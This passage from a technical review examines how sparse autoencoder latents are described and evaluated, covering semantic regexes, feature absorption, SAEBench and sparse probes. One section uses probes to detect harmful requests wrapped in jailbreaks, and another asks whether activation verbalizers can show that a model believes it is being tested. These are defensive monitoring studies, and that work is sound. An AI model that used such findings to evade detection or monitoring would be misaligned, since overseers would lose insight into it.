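Boggust and colleagues used FADE's measures, plus detection and fuzzing scored as balanced accuracy. They tested SAEs on GPT-2 Small (about 25,000 latents per layer) and Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000 and 65,000), sampling 100 latents from every layer. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored all the descriptions. Each cell below gives the score for the better of two plain-English methods, then the score for semantic regexes.

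| Measure | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.28 |

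Boggust and colleagues call this performance "on par" with natural language. That seems generous, because natural language does better in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and by a wide margin on purity. Their statistical test, which allowed a shortfall of 5 per cent, established parity for clarity on all three sets of SAEs, for detection on GPT-2 and for responsiveness on the largest Gemma SAEs.

The gap stayed when the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the judge on a sample of GPT-2 latents, because purity rose by about the same amount for both kinds of description. Part of the gap might still come from the judge having to learn the language from a short prompt.

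Semantic regexes were shorter than English descriptions, with a median length of 41 characters against 139 for the better English method. When GPT-4o mini described a latent repeatedly from different samples of its activating text, it produced identical semantic regexes 33.6 per cent of the time and never produced identical descriptions with that English method. That comparison favours any terse notation, since two English sentences can mean the same thing in different words.

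People also seem to understand the notation. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts from their own organisation descriptions of latents and asked them to write phrases that would activate each latent and one near miss that wouldn't. Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of 12 latents. The researchers chose only latents with accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the study measures how well people understand a correct description.

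Some descriptions failed because they were too short. `[:field musician:]` described a latent for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but it wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would activate the latent strongly. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, participants wrote single words like "Monday", which barely activated a latent that responds to days within full sentences.

### Longer descriptions in later layers

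Because the descriptions have countable parts, Boggust and colleagues could compare layers, using 1,000 latents from each. Latents in early layers mostly got short descriptions, often a single primitive. In later layers, descriptions had more parts on average, sequences and alternatives were more common, and categories of meaning replaced forms of a word.

The same explainer described every layer, so a fixed habit of GPT-4o mini would not by itself produce the trend. The obvious explanation is that later latents represent more abstract things. They may also be harder to describe by what triggers them because they are more closely tied to what the model outputs next. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It has no simple description in terms of input, and its detection score was only 0.6. They point out that describing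 what activates such a latent means approximating everything the model has computed up to that point, while its effect can be obvious from a few words of output. A latent with a long semantic regex might therefore do something simple.

### Describing what a latent causes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes latents by their effect on the model's output, using two methods. The first, vocabulary projection, multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits. An explainer then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Bricken and colleagues made nearly the same calculation for the Arabic latent. In a model deeper than theirs, however, later layers can transform what an early latent writes, and vocabulary projection worked worst for early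 layers. The second method, token change, amplifies the latent on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits change most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every description against both the latent's inputs and its effect on the model's output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the latent was more active on average for the first five. In the output test, a judge had to pick which of three sets of text fitted the description. One set was written with this latent amplified and the other two with other latents amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

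Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on output did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 points. For Gemma 2, combining the two kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. The input test is lenient because even the smallest excess counts as a pass.

One latent is active on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together, these descriptions suggest a latent for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would reveal alone. The researchers compared the input and output descriptions of 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 cases the two were similar. In 23 they combined into something more informative, in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in 13 they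 had no clear relation. So even among latents with good descriptions, a label based only on activating text was often incomplete.

Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate "dead" latents, which never activate on the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated prompts for 1,850 of these from the tokens they promote or suppress, and activated 62 per cent of those in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. This shows that many "dead" latents can be active, but it is weaker evidence that their descriptions are right, since only 70 of the 576 activated latents responded to a sentence written from the description. Most responded to a single token placed after the start-of-text marker.

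Both methods rely on the model's vocabulary, so they have little to offer for a latent that tracks a token's position.

### Harder passages and revised descriptions

Random inactive passages make an easy test, because nearly any description that mentions politics will separate "Senator Clark" from a recipe. A better test of `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` would include "Doctor Clark" and "the senator arrived", which each match only one part of the description.

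*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds such tests from the dictionary itself. For each latent, it uses up to 50 hard passages, in which the latent is inactive but one with a similar decoder direction is active, alongside 50 random ones. Two models from different companies write descriptions and then score each other's. The hard passages are much better than the random ones at exposing a description that is too broad. However, they aren't a random sample of text, so their error rate cannot be used in the precision formula, and researchers need the random passages as well.

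When a test shows that a description is wrong, researchers can correct it. *SAGE* (2025) automates this with a language model that proposes several explanations of a latent, tests them on the SAE and revises them over several rounds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports how inaccurate unrevised labels can be. Neuronpedia had described one latent as web development instructions, but text written from that label did not activate it at all. The corrected description was about the programming language Dart. Another latent was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but turned out to be active on the word "Hates" in film titles.

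These two cases are meant to show the method at its best. Testing with generated text is also biased toward narrow descriptions. If the film-title latent were also active on other things, text about films with "Hates" in the title would never show it. A revised description needs to be checked again against the latent's natural activations, including weak ones.

Because a unit may respond to several meanings, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, groups the texts that activate it into five clusters and describes each cluster separately. The paper then measures how reliably text written from a description activates the unit more than ordinary text does. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method. For latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, the best of five scored only 0.54, below the 0.62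 of Neuronpedia's single descriptions, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The measure may understate how well descriptions fit units that rarely activate, because the paper's formula counts a tie as a failure, and two texts that both fail to activate a latent are tied. Still, these results give little sign that most descriptions of SAE latents fall short because they omit separate meanings.

### One label on a hundred latents

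A description may be accurate and still fail to distinguish its latent from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents across 18 layers.

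The headline numbers overstate the problem somewhat. Latents in two different models can't be identical, but that is no reason to expect their labels to differ. Within one model, latents in neighbouring layers of the residual stream may well follow the same variable. Labels that recur at a single site are stronger evidence. Ten latents at a single site had the label "she", and nine at a single site had the label "he". If these latents behave differently, the labels leave out the difference. The annotators' notes suggest that the label "plural nouns" also left out differences, because individual latents with that label were active mainly in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages.

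Ordinary scoring cannot detect this, because two latents that are active on the same test passages and have the same description get the same score. McCann proposes comparing a latent with the latents most often active on the same text. A judge sees one passage that activates only the first latent and one that activates only one of the others, and picks the passage that fits the description better. A description equally true of both would score about 0.5, even if it does well on a detection test. McCann did not run this comparison with a language model as judge.

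Boggust and colleagues treat shared descriptions as an advantage. Two latents in different layers of Gemma activate on the word "Advertisement", and both received the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, which makes the redundancy easy to see. But a shared label is a success only if the latents do the same thing, which cannot be determined from the label alone.

### Descriptions without a dictionary

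In 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use English in place of an SAE's dictionary. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor closely rebuild the activation. The text describes a whole activation instead of a single latent, but it raises the same question about what a good description proves.

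A description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions from a system of this kind picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple linear probes nevertheless classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a verbalizer whose text says that a model believes it is being tested. An activation that only recorded the artificial style of the prompt would pass the same checks.

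Another worry is that the verbalizer reconstructs the nearby text and guesses from that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence against this. In models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the verbalizer's text named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, although the hints might sometimes give it away. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They added and subtracted the activations for words, as in an analogy, and the text mostly named the answer and rarely the subtracted word.

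### From describable to real

A latent can have a short, accurate description without being one of the model's own variables. The latent for b in the two-number network had a perfect description and no effect on the output. A good description still needs some explanation, because an arbitrary pattern of activity would hardly ever have one and the SAE's training objective does not involve English. But the explanation could lie in the text, as in Heimersheim's Wikipedia example, since written language is already organised into words, topics and grammar. SAEs trained on models with random weights reportedly get similar interpretability scores.

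A description also depends on the vocabulary of whoever writes it. If a latent is active on feminine nouns in French, someone who knows about grammatical gender can describe it in two words, while someone without the concept would have to list thousands of nouns. Boggust and colleagues fitted their language to existing latents until it could describe all of them. Their success in describing more latents of the same kind is good evidence that the language is useful, but much weaker evidence that models divide the world into symbols, lexemes and fields.

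A rich enough language can also describe things that don't belong together. For example, the semantic regex `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` describes a latent active on clothes and on the name Ernest. Any description that covers everything a latent responds to, related or not, would get a perfect input score on FADE. A description could therefore be perfectly accurate even if the latent merges two of the model's variables.

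The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model might use a variable that has no short description. For example, a variable might be active after several thousand memorised word pairs that have nothing in common except that the same token tends to follow them. The variable would have a real effect, but the shortest description of what triggers it might be the full list of pairs. *DECODE* (2026) separates three places where automated interpretation can fail: the SAE, the explainer and the measure. A low score could come from any of them, or from a variable that nobody has a word for.

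## First letters and harmful requests: checking latents against labelled concepts

In the methods so far, researchers start with a latent and look for words that fit it. They can also start with a concept and look for a latent that matches it. This requires reliably labelled examples, which exist for only a small share of the concepts a model might represent. But with labels, researchers can count a latent's mistakes without relying on anyone's description of it.

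Spelling provides especially good labels because everyone agrees which words start with S. A language model also has to learn the first letter of each token, since it receives "short" as one unit rather than five letters.

### A latent for words that start with S

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream at that last word and trained a linear probe on it for each letter of the alphabet. Then they searched SAEs that Google had published for the model, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest.

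No SAE matched the probes' average F1 score. In the sparser SAEs, which had a low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision and low recall. In those with a high L0, they had low precision and high recall. The best L0 also differed between letters.

In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to track words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 is active on "short" instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "SHORT", and anyone who read its top examples would label it as a latent for "short".

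Chanin and colleagues set the latents to zero one at a time to find out which one carries the first letter of "short". They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent's effect came close to 0.5. When they removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the "starts with S" probe and repeated the test, zeroing what remained had no significant effect. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as strongly active as latent 6510 normally is, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction.

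So the model does use the information that "short" starts with S. Anyone who took latent 6510 for the model's own "starts with S" variable would wrongly conclude that this variable is off when the model processes "short".

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. It is often harmless. For example, one of the Gemma SAEs has a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and together they cover the letter.

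Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to activate on some examples that fit its label, and a more specific latent supplies the missing direction, as latent 1085 does on "short". A reader could not guess from the label which examples are exceptions.

Chanin and colleagues used sparse probing to tell the two apart. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses only k latents, chosen for their relevance to the concept. They counted an extra latent as part of a split if raising k by one improved F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later addition raised it by less than 0.01. For N, adding a second latent made little difference.

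The researchers then looked at tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of the split latents were inactive. For each one, they estimated how much deleting each active latent would hurt the model's answer. They counted a case of absorption if the most important latent's effect exceeded the next one's by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate for a letter is

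absorption rate = cases of absorption / tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and a few they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates varied widely between letters and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at examples, but they report that any required lead between 0.5 and 3 would work about as well.

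These rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases where several latents share the missing direction or the general latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model writes its answer, so deleting it from the original word no longer affects that answer.

Absorption might also help explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary has more specific latents, which could fire in place of a general one on some inputs.

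### Why the training objective favours absorption

The sparsity penalty causes this. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for the word "short". The activation contains p without c on most words that start with S, but contains p + c on "short".

If the dictionary has one latent along p and another along c, both are active on "short", and the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose the second latent points along p + c instead. It can reconstruct "short" alone, with activity √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as exact, but only if the latent for p stays inactive on "short". Its encoder can arrange this by reading the direction p − c:

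on other S words: p · (p − c) = 1

on "short": (p + c) · (p − c) = 1 − 1 = 0.

In the earlier example, u and v always occurred together and merged into one latent. Here p often occurs without c, so the SAE can learn the direction of p exactly. The error is in when the latent activates. A test that only compared decoder directions with the true ones would therefore give the "starts with S" latent a perfect score.

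Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption helps as well. They let the general latent read p − δc and the specific latent write c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ, and the expected penalty is

P(p and c) × (2 − δ) + P(p without c).

Their version lets the specific latent's direction grow longer as δ rises, so the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1. If every direction must have length one, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. In both versions, each step towards absorption lowers the loss, so training the same SAE for longer or optimising it better would not prevent absorption.

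They also showed absorption arising in training. They built artificial activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only alongside another. Absorption also appeared in a variant of TopK, which had no L1 penalty, because it frees one of the k active latents to represent something else. Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength, or when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time.

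*HiPACE* (2026) works out when a related saving pays off. Suppose k specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together and share a general direction, fruit. An SAE can give each its own latent, or use a single latent for fruit and lose whatever distinguishes them. If the distinctive part of each concept has size α, the first option costs k active latents, while the second costs one active latent and a squared error of kα². The second is cheaper once the penalty weight λ exceeds

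α²k / (k − 1).

With two concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. In this case the general concept absorbs the specific ones, whereas the latent for "short" absorbed part of a general concept.

### SAEBench's eight tests

The first-letter task covers 26 concepts, all of the same kind. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made it one of eight tests in their public benchmark, *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

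| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a latent's activity from a description |
| Sparse probing | How well one, two or five latents classify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often other latents take over part of a first-letter latent's work |
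| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave related facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and spares other knowledge |

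The loss-recovered score is (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with reconstructed activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. A score of 1 means that reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of unlimited size with a separate latent for every activation, which would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but still explain nothing.

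Their absorption test measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. It works at every layer because it doesn't require deleting latents and watching the output, and it also detects partial absorption and absorption by several latents. However, skipping the deletion step leaves weaker evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but worse on absorption. A researcher who relied on the two most familiar scores would therefore choose SAEs with more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were a partial exception, since their absorption scores worsened only slightly with size. They contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. A small inner dictionary has no room for a "short" latent, so its "starts with S" latent has to cover "short" too. Matryoshka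 SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at typical L0 values, although they reconstructed activations somewhat less well than the leading designs.

The benchmark's sparse-probing scores, by contrast, differed little between SAE designs. All the SAEs clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a baseline that used individual dimensions of the residual stream. This shows that latents are better than raw dimensions, but not how they compare with a direction learned from labels.

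Later researchers have also used the first-letter tests. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses them to evaluate a design with an explicit hierarchy, and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4.

### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

SAE latents should make good classifiers if the SAE has recovered the model's variables and the concept is one of them or a simple combination of a few. A classifier limited to those latents is less able to learn accidental patterns than one that can weigh every dimension of the activation, so it should need fewer examples and stay more accurate when the text changes. If it doesn't, the SAE has missed something, the concept isn't a simple combination of the model's variables, or limiting the classifier to those latents doesn't give the expected advantage.

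Losing to a probe on ordinary test data means less, since the probe was trained on labels for that purpose. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on difficult conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

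For each task, they ran the model on the prompts and recorded its activations at the last token. They selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

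To measure what SAE probes add, the researchers imitated someone who has several methods available and must choose one before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The difference between the two scores is the SAE probes' contribution. Simply comparing the best of many SAE probes with a baseline on test data would favour SAEs unfairly, because with enough attempts one will succeed by luck.

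With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance fell slightly, because some of those probes did better on the validation data than on the test data. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting, or when the researchers randomly reversed up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were wrong too in that last test, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

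They also built or borrowed test sets for eight tasks in which the text differed from the training text, for instance because it was in another language. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on a French translation. The researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French.

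It's debatable whether this is a fault in the latent. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was wrong or at least incomplete, but the model could have a variable specifically for the English phrase, and the latent could match it perfectly. Karne's Serbian experiment suggests that some latents respond to the same thing written in different ways, so researchers have to check each case.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes failed because they included irrelevant latents. For each of three tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by relevance, based on the latents' descriptions. Keeping only the top latent raised AUC on the shifted text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change of text, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

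### Advantages that better baselines removed

Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues first used only the last token, and their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When they let SAE probes use the whole prompt in the same way, on 60 tasks, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent.

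However, the baselines were still restricted to the last token. The researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to and computes

[softmax over tokens t of (xₜ · q)] · [xₜ · v],

where xₜ is the activation at token t, q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is the direction that the probe reads. With this baseline included, SAE probes won 8.7 per cent of the time. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from seeing more of the prompt.

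The latents also helped find faults in datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it seemed to be active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. The logistic regression probe, when applied to 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, which revealed the same fault.

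A result on grammar is more favourable to SAEs. One latent seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with a standard dataset's labels really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the single latent was right more often than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A classifier that can adjust the weight of only one latent has little capacity to fit wrong labels. But logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences.

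The project's two lead researchers were more optimistic at first. They originally titled their earlier post *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, and later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one concept in more depth. They wanted to detect whether a user's request to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B was harmful, and they counted a request as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

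The researchers took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and made both harder to recognise. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. To test on unfamiliar data, they used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating a request in capitals. They had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

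An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Sparse probes with more latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The researchers had predicted that the sparse probes would generalise better.

The SAEs had learned mostly from ordinary text, so the researchers trained them further on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, so that the probe could draw on every latent at once. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data (0.039 with the extra training). The problem was therefore partly that the SAEs had discarded relevant information,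 and not only that they had spread it over many latents.

As in the study of 113 datasets, the latents helped the researchers find faults in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to track question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the reported scores may understate what the SAEs contributed.

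The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of several disappointing results, its own and other people's, and said that this experiment alone would not have been enough. It offered several possible explanations for the experiment's result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some, or its latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. The experiment doesn't show which of these is right.

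### Questions that have no answer

The linear probe's success on unfamiliar jailbreaks shouldn't be taken as typical. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a question can be answered from the information given, a concept that takes very different forms. A passage may or may not contain the requested date, an equation may include a variable with no value, and a question about someone's age may concern a film star or an invented person.

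The researchers used SAEs with about 131,000 latents for a chat version of Gemma 2. They searched for the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions. At layer 31, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on other SQuAD questions, compared with 0.9 for linear probes.

Neither method was reliable across the other datasets, although both did well on the equations. A few latents matched the linear probe on a similar set of passages, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly. The latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved the results only on SQuAD.

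At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for three of the other datasets, but these were not the ones the search on SQuAD had picked. They conclude that the usual way of searching for latents can fail even when good ones exist. But the model may have no general variable for answerability, only separate ones for missing dates, undefined variables and unknown people. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, some latent will probably separate almost any two sets of examples, so finding a different one for each dataset is only weak evidence of a shared concept.

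Linear probes beat SAE latents in other fields too. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a model that analyses neutrino detector signals, a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the paper's tests for that property. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a similar gap for images, with an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier and 0.897 for the best combination of latents, though the classifier had more help from labels. *SynthSAEBench* found the gap on artificial activations as well. However, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

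### Harmful and "schmarmful" intent

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's interpretation in a discussion of its post. In his view, even an SAE that divided activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary probes. The experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

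A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. This is reasonable if the goal is to detect harmful requests, but less convincing as evidence about the model's own variables, because the "right" concept in this experiment came from the people who built the datasets.

Another commenter in the same discussion made this point with an invented word. Suppose the model represents "schmarmful" intent instead of harmful intent as people define it, and the two have a correlation of 0.98. A perfect SAE would find schmarmful intent but do worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, because the probe learns the human definition directly from the labels. Anyone trying to understand the model would still want to know about schmarmful intent.

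People could use that argument to excuse almost any poor score, so they need separate evidence that the model's concept differs from the human one. The argument also doesn't explain why a probe on the SAE's reconstructions did worse, since that probe didn't need any latent to match the label. It is weak against the first-letter results too, because Chanin and colleagues showed that the model's answer on "short" depends on the probe's direction, whereas the DeepMind researchers showed only that a probe can detect harmful intent in the activations. Absorption is therefore better evidence than the harmful-intent result that SAE latents fail to match the model's variables, even though the first-letter concept is trivial.

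*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs on different grounds. It argues that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers already know the concept they want to detect or act on. Training a linear probe requires labels, and nobody can label a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE can suggest one, such as an unexpected factor that biases a model's output or predicts a patient's health. The question-mark latent is a small example, since the DeepMind researchers doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

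This is a good defence of SAEs as tools, but a latent can help with discovery without being one of the model's own variables. The question-mark latent revealed a difference between two datasets, and would have done so even if the model never used it. Marks accepted another commenter's view that SAEs are closer to clustering methods than to a way of finding the directions a model uses, and said he had already been treating them that way.

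Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, criticizes most comparisons in *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* for using clean labels and text similar to the training data. That criticism doesn't fit the two largest comparisons well, since Kantamneni and colleagues reversed up to half of the training labels and the DeepMind team tested unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for instance by excluding those that seem irrelevant. The experiment in which o1 ranked latents by their descriptions came close to this but produced only small gains. The commenter who invented schmarmful intent proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. The labels would then come from the model rather than a dataset's designers. A linear probe might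 still outperform the latents, but a mismatch between human concepts and the model's would be a less plausible explanation.

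## Synthetic activations whose features are known

The argument over harmful and "schmarmful" intent is hard to settle because nobody has a list of the model's own variables. In tests of recoverability, researchers avoid this problem by building the activations from directions they have chosen and then checking whether an SAE finds them.

*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* presents the task as a game in three dimensions. One player secretly picks three directions at right angles and gives the other player many points, each a combination of two of those directions. The points lie on three planes, and any two of the planes meet along one of the chosen directions. Sparsity makes this solution possible, because if all three features were active in every point, there would be no planes to find.

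### The toy result of 2022

An early success came in 2022 from Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at an AI safety company. They drew random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions. Some features were active more often than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and scored it by mean max cosine similarity:

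MMCS = average over true features fᵢ of maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ),

where dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. The SAE recovered the features almost completely when the penalty's weight was between about 0.03 and 0.3, even if the dictionary was up to eight times too large. When the weight was too low, the SAE could reconstruct the activations well and still recover the features badly.

*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the result with new code. The L1 penalty distorts the features' strengths, as a reader of the original post pointed out, but their directions can still be exactly right. For example, if a latent has to reproduce the number 2 and the loss is (2 − x)² + x, the loss is lowest at x = 1.5.

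Many toy experiments of this kind have used fewer than ten independent features. Conjecture's problem was probably easy because it had only two features per dimension. Independence can't be the reason, since its features were correlated. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, because researchers expect the models to have very many features.

Crowding matters because features interfere with one another. Suppose an encoder measures a feature by how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. Random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n. If K other features are active with strength 1, their overlaps add up to a random error of about √(K/n), which is 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions. An inactive feature then has about a 1.3 per cent chance of measuring 1 or more. With 200 features in total, about two inactive features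 measure that high. With 3,200 features, about 40 inactive ones do, compared with only about 10 of the 20 active ones.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs under this more crowded condition. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ.

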